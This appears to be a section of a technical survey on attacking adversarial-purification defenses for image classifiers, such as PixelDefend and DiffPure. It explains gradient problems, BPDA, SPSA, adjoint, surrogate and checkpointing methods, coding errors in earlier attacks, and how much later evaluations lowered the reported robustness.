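PGD may still work when the gradient is tiny. Under an ℓ∞ budget, it uses only the sign of each derivative, so a derivative of 10⁻²⁰ moves a pixel value as far as a derivative of 10 does. The attack stops only when the computer rounds the derivative to zero. A gradient multiplied by 0.9 at each step reaches the smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic, about 10⁻⁴⁵, after almost 1,000 steps. In 16-bit arithmetic, it reaches the limit after about 160. Multiplying the loss by a large constant before backpropagation can delay the rounding to zero.

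A huge gradient can be computed correctly and still be useless to an attacker. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a typical PGD step is 2/255, or about 0.008. With a derivative of one million, the predicted change in loss over such a step is almost 8,000, but the loss rarely exceeds a few tens. The slope must therefore change within a tiny fraction of the step, so the attacker can infer little from the gradient at the starting point about the loss at the end of the step. Huge gradients also occur without long chains. Athalye and colleagues found them in a defense that randomly switched off parts of a network, where division by numbers very close to zero caused them.

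An undefined gradient arises when a purifier rounds its values, picks the most probable option or compresses the image. The software may report an error, or it may return zero, which looks just like a gradient that has vanished. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, got around this problem with simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which estimates slopes without derivatives. The attacker picks a random vector v whose entries are all +1 or −1, evaluates the loss on both sides of the current image, and computes

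[ L(x + δv) − L(x − δv) ] / (2δ) · v

SPSA estimates the gradient by averaging over many random vectors. Because the two test images are a finite distance apart, it can detect an overall slope in a function that is flat almost everywhere, like a staircase. Uesato and colleagues tested it on an ImageNet classifier that JPEG-compressed each image before classifying it. With changes of up to two colour levels, the classifier kept 15% accuracy against attacks computed without the compression, and 0% against SPSA.

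Averaging a noisy gradient over N independent runs reduces its random error by a factor of √N, so 20 runs reduce it by a factor of about 4.5. For the energy-based purifier, Hill and colleagues found that their BPDA attack gained little from averaging over more than 20 to 30 runs. That attack did not differentiate through the chaotic chain, and an attack that does could need far more runs.

Finally, an exact and useful gradient may exist but take too much memory to compute. Ordinary backpropagation stores every intermediate result, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps. Memory-saving methods exist, but many evaluators have used approximate gradients instead, and an attack may then be weak because of the approximation.

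*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) attributes the difficulty of attacking diffusion purifiers to vanishing or exploding gradients, memory use and randomness. It argues that gradients vanish or explode because the purifier is so deep. DiffPure can run a network with tens of layers hundreds of times, which makes thousands of layers in all. But most of these layers are inside a network whose output changes the image only slightly at each step, so the number of layers is a poor guide to the size of the end-to-end gradient.

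### An illustration with Gaussian data

As a simplified illustration, DiffPure's gradient can be calculated exactly when each "image" is a single number drawn from a Gaussian distribution with variance s².

The noising part has derivative √α, where α is short for α(t*). For the denoising part, Nie and colleagues derived the exact value √α s² / (αs² + 1 − α), which they used to check their method of computing gradients. Multiplying the two gives the end-to-end derivative:

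αs² / (αs² + 1 − α)

The number of steps doesn't appear in this formula. The denominator is the total variance of the noisy input, of which αs² comes from the data and 1 − α from the noise. The derivative is therefore the data's share of the variance.

DiffPure's main CIFAR-10 setting is t* = 0.1. With the usual linear noise schedule, in which β rises from 0.1 to 20, the integral of β up to t* is 0.1095, so α = exp(−0.1095) ≈ 0.896. The table shows the resulting derivatives, including those for a version of DiffPure that adds the same noise but removes it by solving a deterministic equation. For Gaussian data, that version's derivative is the square root of DiffPure's.

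| Variance s² | Standard deviation in colour levels | Derivative with DiffPure | Derivative with deterministic denoising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 127 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 13 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| 0.0001 | 1.3 | 0.0009 | 0.03 |

All three rows describe chains of the same length, about 100 steps. When s² = 1, each denoising step multiplies a small change by a factor between 0.999 and 1, and 90% of the change gets through the whole purifier. When s² = 0.0001, almost none of it does. Gradients therefore shrink along directions in which the data hardly vary, and chain length alone does not make them vanish.

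In this example, a small derivative also means that the purifier is removing the attacker's change. The purifier is linear, so the derivative accurately gives the effect of a change of any size. If the data vary by only about one level in some direction, an attacker's change of eight levels in that direction moves the purified value by less than a hundredth of a level. An evaluator who finds a small gradient therefore can't assume either that the attack is broken or that the defense is robust.

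An image can change in thousands of directions, and the purifier affects some more than others. Photographs vary greatly in their broad patterns of brightness but much less in fine-grained patterns of unrelated pixel values. In a Gaussian model, the end-to-end gradient would keep most of its strength along the broad changes and lose it along the fine patterns. An attacker could still use it to find changes that survive purification, provided the classifier responds to them.

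An experiment by Nie and colleagues also suggests that the length of the sampling chain did not stop gradient attacks on DiffPure. They compared random and deterministic denoising with the same diffusion model, t* and step size. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, the random version kept 70.6% accuracy and the deterministic version 39.9%, so gradients through a chain of this length were still useful to the attack. The Gaussian example suggests that part of the gap is a real difference in robustness, since deterministic denoising lets more of a change to the input through. But random denoising also makes gradients noisier, so this comparison cannot show how much of the 70.6% was due to a weaker attack.

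The Gaussian example has no boundary between classes. Suppose instead that the data form two tight clusters at −1 and +1, one for each class. At the same noise level, the slope of DiffPure's average output is about 2.2 halfway between the clusters but only about 0.04 at either cluster. A single run nearly always ends in one of the clusters with a gradient close to zero, and only the rare run near the dividing line has an enormous gradient. An attack that starts from a clean image therefore begins where the average slope is small and where the gradients of most single runs give almost no information about it.

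### PixelDefend's end-to-end test

Song and colleagues, who designed PixelDefend, tried to attack the purifier and classifier together. They gave three reasons why adversarial examples against the combined system would be hard to find. They acknowledged that their evidence was empirical, promised to release their code, and invited others to attack the defense.

The most direct evidence of vanishing gradients came from Song and colleagues, who unrolled PixelDefend's value-by-value search into a differentiable network and attacked it with the basic iterative method, an early form of PGD. The attack took about ten hours for 100 images on one graphics card. The images it returned were identical to the originals, and none of them fooled PixelDefend. Song and colleagues concluded that the unrolled network was so deep that its gradients had vanished.

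The unchanged images are more informative than a low success rate would be. With a budget of eight levels, this attack takes ten steps, and each step moves any colour value with a non-zero derivative by one full level, however small the derivative. If the images were identical to the originals, the computed gradient must have been zero almost everywhere, so the attack had not searched for adversarial examples.

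The gradient could have vanished because of depth, if the product of Jacobians became too small for the computer to represent. Another possible cause is that PixelDefend chooses the most probable whole number. A slight change to the input usually leaves that choice unchanged, so its derivative is zero. A differentiable version must replace the choice with something smoother, but if the replacement is almost as abrupt, its derivative will still be near zero almost everywhere. In either case, the result was evidence about the attack rather than the defense.

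Song and colleagues also expected a gradient attack to encounter the same rough landscape that had made their gradient-based search for more probable images fail. This argument has some merit, because an exact end-to-end gradient must pass through the PixelCNN. But an attacker only needs the classifier to make a mistake, and doesn't have to find the most probable image.

The earlier difficulty with gradient descent came at least partly from how the original PixelCNN represents probabilities. It treats the 256 possible colour values as separate categories. Uesato and colleagues used a later version that describes the probabilities with smooth curves over the range of colours, and ordinary gradient descent did increase the likelihood under that version.

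The third reason was that the PixelCNN and the classifier were trained separately. Song and colleagues argued that the direction that makes an image more probable therefore correlates little with the direction that makes the classifier fail, so an attacker would struggle to do both at once. But low correlation does not mean the goals conflict. Two random directions in a 3,072-dimensional space are almost at right angles, so moving along one has little effect on progress along the other. The attacker would face a real obstacle only if every change that misled the classifier also made the image much less probable.

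Uesato and colleagues tested whether an attacker could achieve both goals. They ran PGD on a combined objective that rewarded misclassification and high likelihood:

J_adv(x) + λ · (−log p(x))

The attack minimizes this sum. J_adv is the classifier's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class, so it is negative when the image is misclassified. The constant λ sets the weight of the likelihood. With changes of up to eight levels, the attack found misclassified images that were more probable than the originals. A likelihood detector set to reject 1% of clean images caught 99.7% of ordinary adversarial images but none of these.

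This refutes the claim that an attacker would struggle to satisfy both networks. It does not show that the new images would also defeat PixelDefend, because the purifier can still alter an image that is already probable.

### Two attacks that avoided the unrolled gradient

Attacks on the purifier itself soon followed. Song and colleagues had reported that PixelDefend with an ordinarily trained classifier reached 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when attacks could change each pixel by up to eight levels. But those attacks targeted only the classifier.

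Athalye and colleagues used BPDA with the same budget and reduced accuracy from 95% on clean images to 9%.

The identity probably works as a stand-in here partly because PixelDefend can change a colour value by at most 16 levels. If the most probable value lies beyond that limit, the purifier usually chooses the edge of the permitted range. That edge rises by one level when the input does, so the identity's derivative of 1 is correct for the direct effect on that colour value. The derivative is wrong where the most probable value lies inside the range, and it ignores effects on later choices, but an attack can still make progress over many steps if enough of the gradient signs are correct.

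Uesato and colleagues avoided gradients by using SPSA to attack the purifier and classifier together, which reduced accuracy to 10% at the same budget. The strongest attack they had transferred from the undefended classifier left accuracy at 75%. They define a system's "obscurity" to an attack as the difference between its true vulnerability and the vulnerability that attack reveals. The true robust accuracy could be no higher than 10%, so the transferred attack had overstated it by at least 65 percentage points.

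Neither group attacked an exact copy of PixelDefend. Athalye and colleagues substituted a newer PixelCNN with available trained weights and converted its smooth probabilities back into 256 categories. Uesato and colleagues replaced the greedy search with gradient descent on the likelihood and warned that exact values might depend on the implementation. Still, two different methods reduced the accuracy of similar purifiers to almost the same level, so the low figures are unlikely to have come from a quirk of one attack or one copy.

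Uesato and colleagues ran two further tests that help to separate the effect of the loop from the effect of purification. The first used a purifier that cleans an image in a single pass through a network, without a search or sampling loop. It kept 75% accuracy on ImageNet against attacks transferred from the undefended classifier, with changes of up to two levels. Ordinary PGD through the purifier and classifier together reduced this to 0%. The second test used an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, which kept 47% accuracy against PGD and 51% against SPSA. SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of the images, so avoiding gradients gained almost nothing against a network whose gradients were already informative.

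Song and colleagues also recommended combining PixelDefend with adversarial training. Against attacks on the classifier alone, PixelDefend raised the accuracy of a network trained on FGSM examples from 0% to 69% at eight levels. Athalye and colleagues tested the combination with a network trained on PGD examples and attacked the whole system with BPDA. The combination was no more robust than the adversarially trained network alone.

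## Exact and approximate gradients when memory runs out

Lack of memory is an especially common obstacle to gradient attacks on diffusion purifiers. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng et al., 2026) lists eleven of these purifiers and marks nine as likely to run out of memory during an attack. Evaluators have responded with three approximations (the adjoint method, the surrogate process and BPDA) and one exact method, checkpointing. A poor approximation or a programming mistake in the exact method can make a purifier look more robust than it is.

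### Why memory grows with every step

Backpropagation uses values that the network computed in the forward pass. If a layer squares its input a, for example, the derivative is 2a, so the software must still have a to compute it. The backward pass starts only after the last step, so by then the software must have stored the values from every layer in every step. If each of K steps produces m bytes of layer values, ordinary backpropagation needs about K × m bytes.

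The images passed from one step to the next take up little of this memory. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, which fill less than 0.8 MB in 32-bit arithmetic. The layer values inside the denoising network take up thousands of times as much. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports using up to 25 GB to backpropagate through five denoising steps at this resolution, including 2 GB for the diffusion model itself. The other 23 GB, spread over the five steps and a final evaluation of the loss, come to nearly 4 GB per step. At that rate, the 150 steps that DiffPure takes on ImageNet would need almost 600 GB.

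Energy-based purifiers process smaller images but take many more steps. Each Langevin step also includes a gradient of the energy, so an attacker has to differentiate that gradient, which requires storing more values. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* measured the memory this computation needs for a single CIFAR-10 image on a 16 GB card. Memory use grew in proportion to the number of steps and exceeded the card's capacity beyond 150 steps, whereas the purifier takes 1,500.

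### The adjoint method

Nie and colleagues knew about this problem when they designed DiffPure, and used the adjoint method to attack their defense. The method stores no intermediate values. It starts from the purified image and recalculates the earlier states by running the denoising equation backwards, while solving a second equation for the gradient.

Write the denoising equation's drift, its non-random part, as F(x, t) = ½β(t)[x + 2s(x, t)]. Let v be the gradient of the loss with respect to the partly purified image at time t. At t = 0, v is the classifier's own gradient. The solver then moves from 0 to t* in steps of Δt:

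x ← x − F(x, t) · Δt − √(β(t)Δt) · n

v ← v + (∂F/∂x)ᵀ v · Δt

The first line undoes a denoising step, using the same noise n as before. The second applies the chain rule to that step. Memory use does not grow with the number of steps, because the solver needs only the current x and v and a way to regenerate the noise.

Nie and colleagues called the result a full gradient, which is correct if the equation is solved perfectly. In practice the purifier takes a finite number of steps, and the first line does not undo them exactly. Each denoising step uses the drift at the noisier image, but on the way back the solver has only the cleaner image, so it has to use the drift there.

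A simple drift shows how the error builds up. If F = −λx and λΔt = 0.1, a denoising step multiplies x by 0.9 and the attempt to undo it multiplies x by 1.1, which leaves 0.99 of the original value. After 100 steps, the reconstruction is 37% of the true starting value. With λΔt = 0.01, it is 99% after the same number of steps. In a real purifier, the method would then evaluate the derivatives of the denoising network at images that the purifier never produced.

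Purification worsens the problem because it is meant to erase differences. Where denoising shrinks a difference, running it backwards enlarges any error by the same factor. In the Gaussian example above, at DiffPure's CIFAR-10 setting, errors would grow by a factor of about 12 in a direction where the data vary by 13 colour levels, and by a factor of about 1,100 where they vary by 1.3.

Nie and colleagues said that the gradient would closely match the true value if the solver's error was small. To test whether such errors affect an attack, Lee and Kim used SODEF, a defense that solves a differential equation but is small enough for ordinary backpropagation. Without SODEF, the underlying classifier kept 53.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. With SODEF, it kept 57.8% when the attack used adjoint gradients and 49.3% when it used gradients from ordinary backpropagation. SODEF therefore reduced robustness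 by about four percentage points, but the adjoint method made it appear to increase robustness by about the same amount.

This effect shows that adjoint gradients can be inaccurate enough to reverse the conclusion about whether a defense is robust. Its size does not carry over to DiffPure, because SODEF is not a diffusion purifier.

The adjoint method does not save time either. In MEFA's tests on a CIFAR-10 diffusion purifier, an attack took 23 minutes per image with adjoint gradients and 18 minutes with checkpointing on the same hardware. Larger batches might speed up the adjoint attack slightly.

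### The surrogate process

Lee and Kim proposed using fewer denoising steps in the attack. A diffusion model can remove a given amount of noise in many small steps or a few large ones, so an attacker can replace DiffPure's 100 steps with ten that are each ten times as long. This needs about a tenth of the memory, which may be little enough for ordinary backpropagation.

At each step, the attacker adds noise to the current image with the usual formula, removes it with the short chain, and backpropagates through that same chain. The evaluator uses the full purifier only after the attack, to score the final image.

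The resulting gradient is exact for the short chain, but the defense uses the long one. How much this matters depends on how closely the short chain imitates the long one. Their outputs seem to be similar, since shortening the chain hardly changed accuracy in the tests by Zhang, Luo and Zhang described above. But similar outputs do not guarantee similar gradients, so a better test is whether attacks succeed more often with exact gradients through the long chain.

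Exact gradients produce modestly stronger attacks than approximate ones. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) attacked DiffPure with both kinds of gradient and decided each label by majority vote over ten purifications. The exact gradients fooled the system on 11 more of the 256 test images. Kassis and colleagues considered this unequivocal proof that exact gradients are better. That is a strong conclusion to draw from 11 images, but MEFA, using separately written code, found a difference of about eight percentage points in the same direction.

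In MEFA's tests, the surrogate attack took about 4 minutes per image, less than a quarter of the time for checkpointing. An evaluator could repeat it four times from different random starts in the time one exact attack takes, so the gap might be smaller if both attacks were given equal computing time. Kassis and colleagues argue that memory is the real constraint and that speed matters little to real attackers, who can prepare their images in advance. But evaluators do have to consider time, since MEFA's exact attacks on the diffusion purifier took nine days for 510 images, using four workstations with three graphics cards each.

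Lee and Kim advised evaluators to backpropagate through the full defense when memory allows, and otherwise to prefer the surrogate to the adjoint method.

### BPDA and purifiers that change the image

BPDA with the identity function avoids the memory problem because the attacker never differentiates the purifier and so does not need to store its layer values. As described above, it worked well against PixelDefend.

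Wang and colleagues investigated why approximating the purifier with the identity works less well against diffusion purifiers. They passed a clean image through several purifiers and mapped how much each one changed it. Averaging neighbouring pixels, adding slight noise and blurring, and JPEG compression all left the image close to the original. The diffusion purifiers made larger, structured changes, even though there was no attack to remove. Wang and colleagues concluded that the identity is a reasonable stand-in for a filter or JPEG compression, but not for a diffusion model.

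This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the maps compare outputs, while an attack depends on derivatives. A blur erases fine patterns, so its derivative is not the identity either, but it lets broad patterns through almost unchanged and treats every image the same way. The derivative of a diffusion purifier depends on the image and on the noise drawn for it. In the Gaussian example, it ranged from 0.9 down to 0.0009, depending on how much the data vary in each direction. Using the identity replaces all these values with 1, so a BPDA attack uses much of its allowed perturbation on patterns that the purifier will remove.

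Attack results fit this account fairly well. Wang and colleagues prepared adversarial images against a diffusion purifier with just three denoising steps, then tested the same images, unchanged, on eight other purifiers. The table shows the share of images that fooled the classifier behind five of those purifiers, with changes of up to four colour levels.

| Purifier | Identity gradient (BPDA) | Gradient through the three-step purifier |
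|---|---|---|
| Averaging filter | 78% | 94% |
| JPEG compression | 54% | 82% |
| DiffPure | 16% | 64% |
| ContrastDiff (diffusion) | 16% | 58% |
| SSNI (diffusion) | 64% | 91% |

The identity gradient did worst against DiffPure and ContrastDiff. It succeeded against SSNI, which adjusts the noise to each image, so the line between diffusion and other purifiers is not sharp. These figures also depend on how well an attack transfers between purifiers. MEFA compared the gradients more directly by attacking the same diffusion purifier with both, and measured 86% accuracy under BPDA and 42% under exact gradients.

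An attacker could in theory replace the identity with a better approximation of the purifier, but Yang and colleagues note that an effective one is hard to find.

The identity is the exact derivative of a well-known purifier by Hill and colleagues. Each Langevin step has the Jacobian I − (τ²/2)∇²U. Their energy network uses leaky ReLU, an activation function made of two straight lines joined at zero. The network is therefore piecewise linear, so its second derivative ∇²U is zero almost everywhere and the Jacobian is I. As MEFA points out, backpropagating through all 1,500 steps then gives the same result as BPDA.

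The energy curves only at the edges where its flat pieces meet. Automatic differentiation does not account for these edges, although the purifier crosses many of them during a long run. The exact derivative can therefore miss most of the effect of a visible change in the input.

MEFA, whose authors include Mitch Hill, the lead designer of the original purifier, dealt with this by training a new energy network with a smooth version of the activation function. Its second derivatives are not zero, so exact gradients differ from BPDA's. Attacks using exact gradients cut the new purifier's accuracy to 6%, compared with 50% under BPDA. This result applies only to the new purifier. The original had similar accuracy under BPDA, 53.5%, so it may well be just as weak, but an attack using the original's exact gradients could not reveal this.

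### Checkpointing

Checkpointing gives the exact gradient without storing all the layer values. The attacker saves only the image at the start of each step, which takes less memory than the step's layer values. During the backward pass, the software reruns one step at a time to recover its layer values, uses them to compute the gradient, and then discards them.

With the steps numbered from 1 to K, where the first adds the noise and the rest remove it, the procedure is:

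```
x[0] = input image
for k = 1 to K:                        # store no layer values
    save x[k-1] and the noise n[k]
    x[k] = step_k(x[k-1], n[k])

v = gradient of the loss at x[K]
for k = K down to 1:
    y = step_k(x[k-1], n[k])           # repeat the step, storing layer values
    v = gradient of sum(y * v) with respect to x[k-1], holding v fixed
    discard the layer values
return v
```

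The line with the sum is a standard way to multiply by a Jacobian without writing it out. If v is held fixed, the derivative of Σᵢ yᵢvᵢ with respect to the step's input is J_kᵀ v. After the last pass through the loop, v equals J₁ᵀ J₂ᵀ … J_Kᵀ times the classifier's gradient, which is the full gradient PGD needs.

The graphics card holds the layer values of only one step at a time, so the memory they take does not depend on K. Saved images and noise still accumulate, but a CIFAR-10 image takes only 12 kB, and 1,500 steps with their noise take under 40 MB. MEFA moves the saved images and noise to the computer's main memory. Kassis and colleagues save only the images and regenerate the noise from a stored seed, the number that starts the random number generator.

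Checkpointing is slower than ordinary backpropagation because the computer carries out every step twice. In MEFA's measurements on the energy-based purifier, it took about twice as long wherever both methods fitted into memory.

### When "exact" code is wrong

Checkpointing gives the correct gradient only if the repeated steps match the original ones and the software tracks every path through which the input affects the loss. Kassis and colleagues found several violations of these conditions in earlier attack code. For individual CIFAR-10 images, they measured the gradient's relative error, which is the length of the difference between the faulty and correct gradients divided by the length of the correct one.

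**Mismatched time steps.** The denoising network takes the current time t as an input. Many researchers solve the denoising equation with torchsde, a library that stores the starting time in a different number format than checkpointing code normally uses. Repeatedly subtracting 0.001 produces different rounding in the two formats, so checkpointing reruns steps at slightly different times, and the discrepancy accumulates. The relative error exceeded 90% once t* reached 0.03, or 30 steps, and was 100% at DiffPure's setting of 0.1.

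Kassis and colleagues took the 100% difference to mean that the faulty gradient was almost at right angles to the correct one. The figure alone does not establish that, since two gradients of equal length at right angles would differ by 141%, and a faulty gradient of nearly zero would also give about 100%. In either case, the gradient would have given the attack little useful information. It is less certain which published attacks had this fault. Kassis and colleagues inferred that several probably did, because torchsde is so widely used.

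In DiffPure, drawing fresh noise when a step is rerun for the backward pass does little harm. Each step starts from a saved image and the noise is added to it, so the noise drops out of the derivative. Fresh noise matters more in guided purifiers such as GDMP, because the guidance term also contains noise. If that noise changes in the rerun, the software differentiates a different computation from the one it ran in the forward pass.

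Even without guidance, a purifier may not produce exactly the same values when a computation is repeated. Nvidia's cuDNN library, which runs the network's basic operations on the graphics card, can use a different routine the second time and round the results differently. For DiffPure, this produced a relative error of about 0.00007, which disappeared when Kassis and colleagues forced the library to use the same routine. An error this small matters only where a derivative is so close to zero that the error might flip its sign.

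**Missing guidance gradients.** In GDMP, the input affects the result through the noisy image at the start and again through the guidance term at every step. Simple checkpointing code follows only the chain of images. The correct gradient needs an extra term for each step:

∇ₓL = (gradient through the chain of images) + Σₖ (∂xₖ/∂x)ᵀ vₖ

Here ∂xₖ/∂x is the direct effect of the input on step k through the guidance, with the previous image held fixed, and vₖ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that step's output. The guidance term is a gradient of a distance, so differentiating it requires second derivatives, which the software does not compute by default.

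Without the guidance gradients, the relative error for GDMP exceeded 10,000 at its usual 36 steps. The faulty gradient must therefore have been about 10,000 times as long as the correct one, and the missing terms would have cancelled almost all of it. Kassis and colleagues called such a gradient essentially meaningless, which is too strong for the gradients used in earlier attacks. They report that no previous attack included guidance gradients, yet Lee and Kim's surrogate attack had already reduced GDMP's accuracy to about 24%, and the corrected attack lowered it only to about 20%. PGD uses only the signs of the gradient's components, so enough of those signs must have been right.

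Ignoring guidance in the gradient computation would be far more serious for some newer purifiers, which start from pure noise and use the input only as guidance. The computation would contain no path from the input to the loss, so the gradient would be zero.

DiffHammer, an attack on diffusion purifiers published in 2024, was supposed to use the surrogate process. Kassis and colleagues read its code and found that it ran the purifier forwards with small steps and saved the images, but then used those images to calculate gradients for steps twice as large, so the two passes no longer described the same chain. At DiffHammer's settings, the relative error was about 100%. The flaw also affected the DiffHammer study's conclusions, because the standard gradient attack it used for comparison relied on the same code.

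Such faults can weaken an attack more than a good approximation does. In a comparison by Kassis and colleagues, an earlier attack with supposedly exact gradients reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 62%, while Lee and Kim's surrogate and the corrected exact attack each reduced it to 48%. Programming faults may not explain the whole gap, since the corrected attack also averaged each gradient over 128 random runs, many more than usual.

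Evaluators can catch these mistakes in two ways. MEFA compared its checkpointed gradients with those from ordinary backpropagation and found agreement to within about 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷, close to the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic. This comparison works only for chains that fit in memory, so it could miss errors that build up over many steps, such as those from mismatched times. Kassis and colleagues compared every recomputed image with the one from the forward pass and required an exact match. Their check works for chains of any length and catches wrong times and wrong noise. But it cannot detect missing guidance gradients, because leaving out a derivative does not change the images, so evaluators need both checks for a guided purifier.

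In the table below, the times in minutes are MEFA's measurements per CIFAR-10 image for a diffusion purifier with 100 denoising steps.

| Method | Memory on the graphics card | Time | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backpropagation | Grows with the number of steps | About half that of checkpointing, if it fits | None beyond rounding |
| Adjoint method | Constant | 23 minutes | Derivatives taken at inaccurately reconstructed images |
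| Surrogate process | Grows with the length of the shorter chain | About 4 minutes | Exact gradient of a different purifier |
| BPDA with the identity | Constant | One forward run of the purifier per gradient | Ignores how the purifier responds to changes |
| Checkpointing | Constant | 18 minutes | None beyond rounding, if the code repeats each step exactly and follows every path from the input |

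## What later evaluations of DiffPure and its successors measured

Nie and colleagues introduced DiffPure in 2022 and reported that it was more robust than the best adversarially trained classifiers, by up to 5.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and up to 7.7 on ImageNet. They measured both margins using AutoAttack with adjoint gradients. Other researchers have since attacked DiffPure with better gradients, and each group measured much lower accuracy.

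### DiffPure on CIFAR-10

Lee and Kim attacked DiffPure through the surrogate process in 2023. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024, in *ADBM*), Kassis and colleagues, and *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* used checkpointing to get exact gradients. The table gives their results for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, with each image scored on one random purification. The PGD+EOT attacks averaged each gradient over 20 purifications. WideResNet-28-10 and WideResNet-70-16 are smaller and larger versions of a standard image classifier.

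| Evaluation | Classifier | Attack | Gradient | Images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | AutoAttack | Adjoint | 512 | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim | WideResNet-28-10 | PGD+EOT | Adjoint | 512 | 74.4% |
| Lee and Kim | WideResNet-28-10 | PGD+EOT | Surrogate | 512 | 46.8% |
| Lee and Kim | WideResNet-70-16 | PGD+EOT | Surrogate | 512 | 51.1% |
| Li and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | PGD+EOT | Exact | 512 | 45.8% |
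| Kassis and colleagues | WideResNet | AutoAttack | Exact | 256 | 48.1% |
| MEFA | WideResNet-28-10 | PGD+EOT | Exact | 510 | 43.5% |

MEFA also averaged the classifier's outputs over 50 purifications of each image, which gave 41.8%.

Lee and Kim measured the largest drop. They kept the purifier, classifier and attack the same but replaced adjoint gradients with surrogate ones, and accuracy fell from 74.4% to 46.8%. Their surrogate removed the noise in 20 steps, whereas DiffPure takes 100. Surrogates with fewer steps made the attack weaker, with accuracy at 50.1% for ten steps and 62.9% for four, but even the four-step surrogate lowered accuracy more than the adjoint method did.

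Lee and Kim also tested a version of DiffPure that removes the noise deterministically in ten steps, few enough for ordinary backpropagation. This version kept 70.5% accuracy against attacks using adjoint gradients and 36.0% against attacks using exact ones. Their SODEF experiment had already shown that adjoint gradients can be misleading, but this test showed it for a diffusion model.

How badly the adjoint method fails seems to depend on how it is set up. Nie and colleagues had attacked their own deterministic version of DiffPure with adjoint gradients and measured 39.9% accuracy, close to Lee and Kim's exact result. Their solver took steps a tenth as long as Lee and Kim's, which may explain the difference, because the adjoint method reconstructs earlier images more accurately with shorter steps. When MEFA reran the adjoint attack on the random version of DiffPure with a small set of images,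 accuracy fell only from 93.3% to 88.3%.

An attack that uses exact gradients can still be weak. Li and colleagues cite a 2023 evaluation that used checkpointing but, in their view, too few attack steps or too little averaging. It left DiffPure at 53.5%, slightly above Lee and Kim's surrogate result for the larger classifier. Li and colleagues used 200 steps and averaged over 20 purifications. Doubling the number of purifications gave 45.6% and doubling the number of steps gave 46.2%, so this attack had stopped improving.

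### Which differences are large enough to trust

These evaluations use a few hundred images because each image takes so much computation. The attack by Li and colleagues runs the denoising network 400,000 times per image.

If the true accuracy is 46%, the accuracy measured on a random sample of 512 images has a standard error of √(0.46 × 0.54 / 512), or about 2.2 points, which gives a 95% margin of about ±4 points. The margin is about ±6 points with 256 images and almost ±10 with 100. The ± values in papers usually describe variation across repeated runs, often on the same images, so they leave out most of this uncertainty.

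The random numbers drawn at test time add more variation. MEFA ran three trials on the same 60 images and measured 48.3%, 56.7% and 58.3% with one purification per image. With 50 purifications per image, the three results were between 55.0% and 58.3%.

The 27-point drop is far outside these margins, and four groups that wrote their attacks separately got similar figures. The original evaluation therefore clearly overstated DiffPure's robustness by more than 20 points. The results with exact gradients range from 43.5% to 48.1%, and these differences are too small to rank the attacks.

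Exact gradients have a modest advantage over a good surrogate. On the larger classifier, the exact-gradient attack by Li and colleagues left accuracy 5.3 points lower than Lee and Kim's surrogate attack did.

### Why AutoAttack did worse than PGD

Lee and Kim found that PGD+EOT was a stronger attack on purifiers than AutoAttack, although AutoAttack is usually stronger against adversarially trained networks. When the attacks used surrogate gradients, DiffPure's accuracy was 63.6% under AutoAttack and 46.8% under PGD+EOT. The gap was 26 points for ADP, a 2021 purifier that adds noise to the input and then takes up to eight steps towards more probable images. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the gaps shrank to 2 points for DiffPure and 6 for ADP.

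Lee and Kim say little about the cause, except that AutoAttack may not suit randomized defenses. Their comparison was also uneven, because they ran PGD for 200 steps and AutoAttack for 100. But the gap widened as the purifier added more noise, which suggests that randomness was at least part of the cause.

A likely mechanism is AutoAttack's step-size control. Its versions of PGD check whether the loss is still rising, shorten the step if progress has stalled, and return to the best image found so far. With a random purifier, the loss at the same image varies between runs. This variation can make a mediocre image look like the best one or cause the attack to shorten its steps too early. Plain PGD makes no such comparisons and keeps taking steps of the same size.

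Later results suggest that this weakness can be avoided. MEFA ran one of AutoAttack's versions of PGD with exact gradients and kept the misclassified image with the highest loss. DiffPure scored 45.7%, about the same as its 43.5% under plain PGD. Kassis and colleagues also used exact gradients, with much more averaging, and reached 48.1% with AutoAttack in only ten steps.

Which image an attack keeps can matter as much as how it updates the image. In one attack that MEFA plots, the first misclassified image had a much lower loss than the images found later. Such an image may have fooled the classifier only because of one unlucky purification, and purifying it again may well restore the right label. Counting that first misclassification will therefore overstate the attack's success. If the evaluator instead saves that image and retests it, the result will understate what a longer attack could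 do.

### Shorter chains were no easier to attack

If DiffPure's remaining robustness came from gradients that vanish in a long chain, a shorter chain should be much easier to attack. Li and colleagues tested this with exact gradients. They kept the amount of noise constant and varied the number of steps used to remove it, for both a deterministic and a random sampler.

| Denoising steps | Clean, deterministic | Attacked, deterministic | Clean, random | Attacked, random |
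|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.5% | 41.2% | 90.5% | 45.8% |
| 10 | 92.2% | 41.0% | 84.8% | 41.0% |
| 5 | 92.4% | 42.2% | 68.8% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 91.8% | 41.4% | 17.6% | not tested |

With the deterministic sampler, purifying in one step was as robust as purifying in a hundred. A single pass through the denoising network involves no long product of Jacobians that could vanish, so the length of the chain cannot explain the remaining 41%. The random sampler lost robustness with fewer steps, but it also lost clean accuracy, because with so few steps it restores both clean and attacked images poorly.

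The first row also helps explain why Nie and colleagues found random denoising about 31 points more robust than deterministic denoising. With exact gradients the advantage is under 5 points, so most of the original gap was probably due to the attack.

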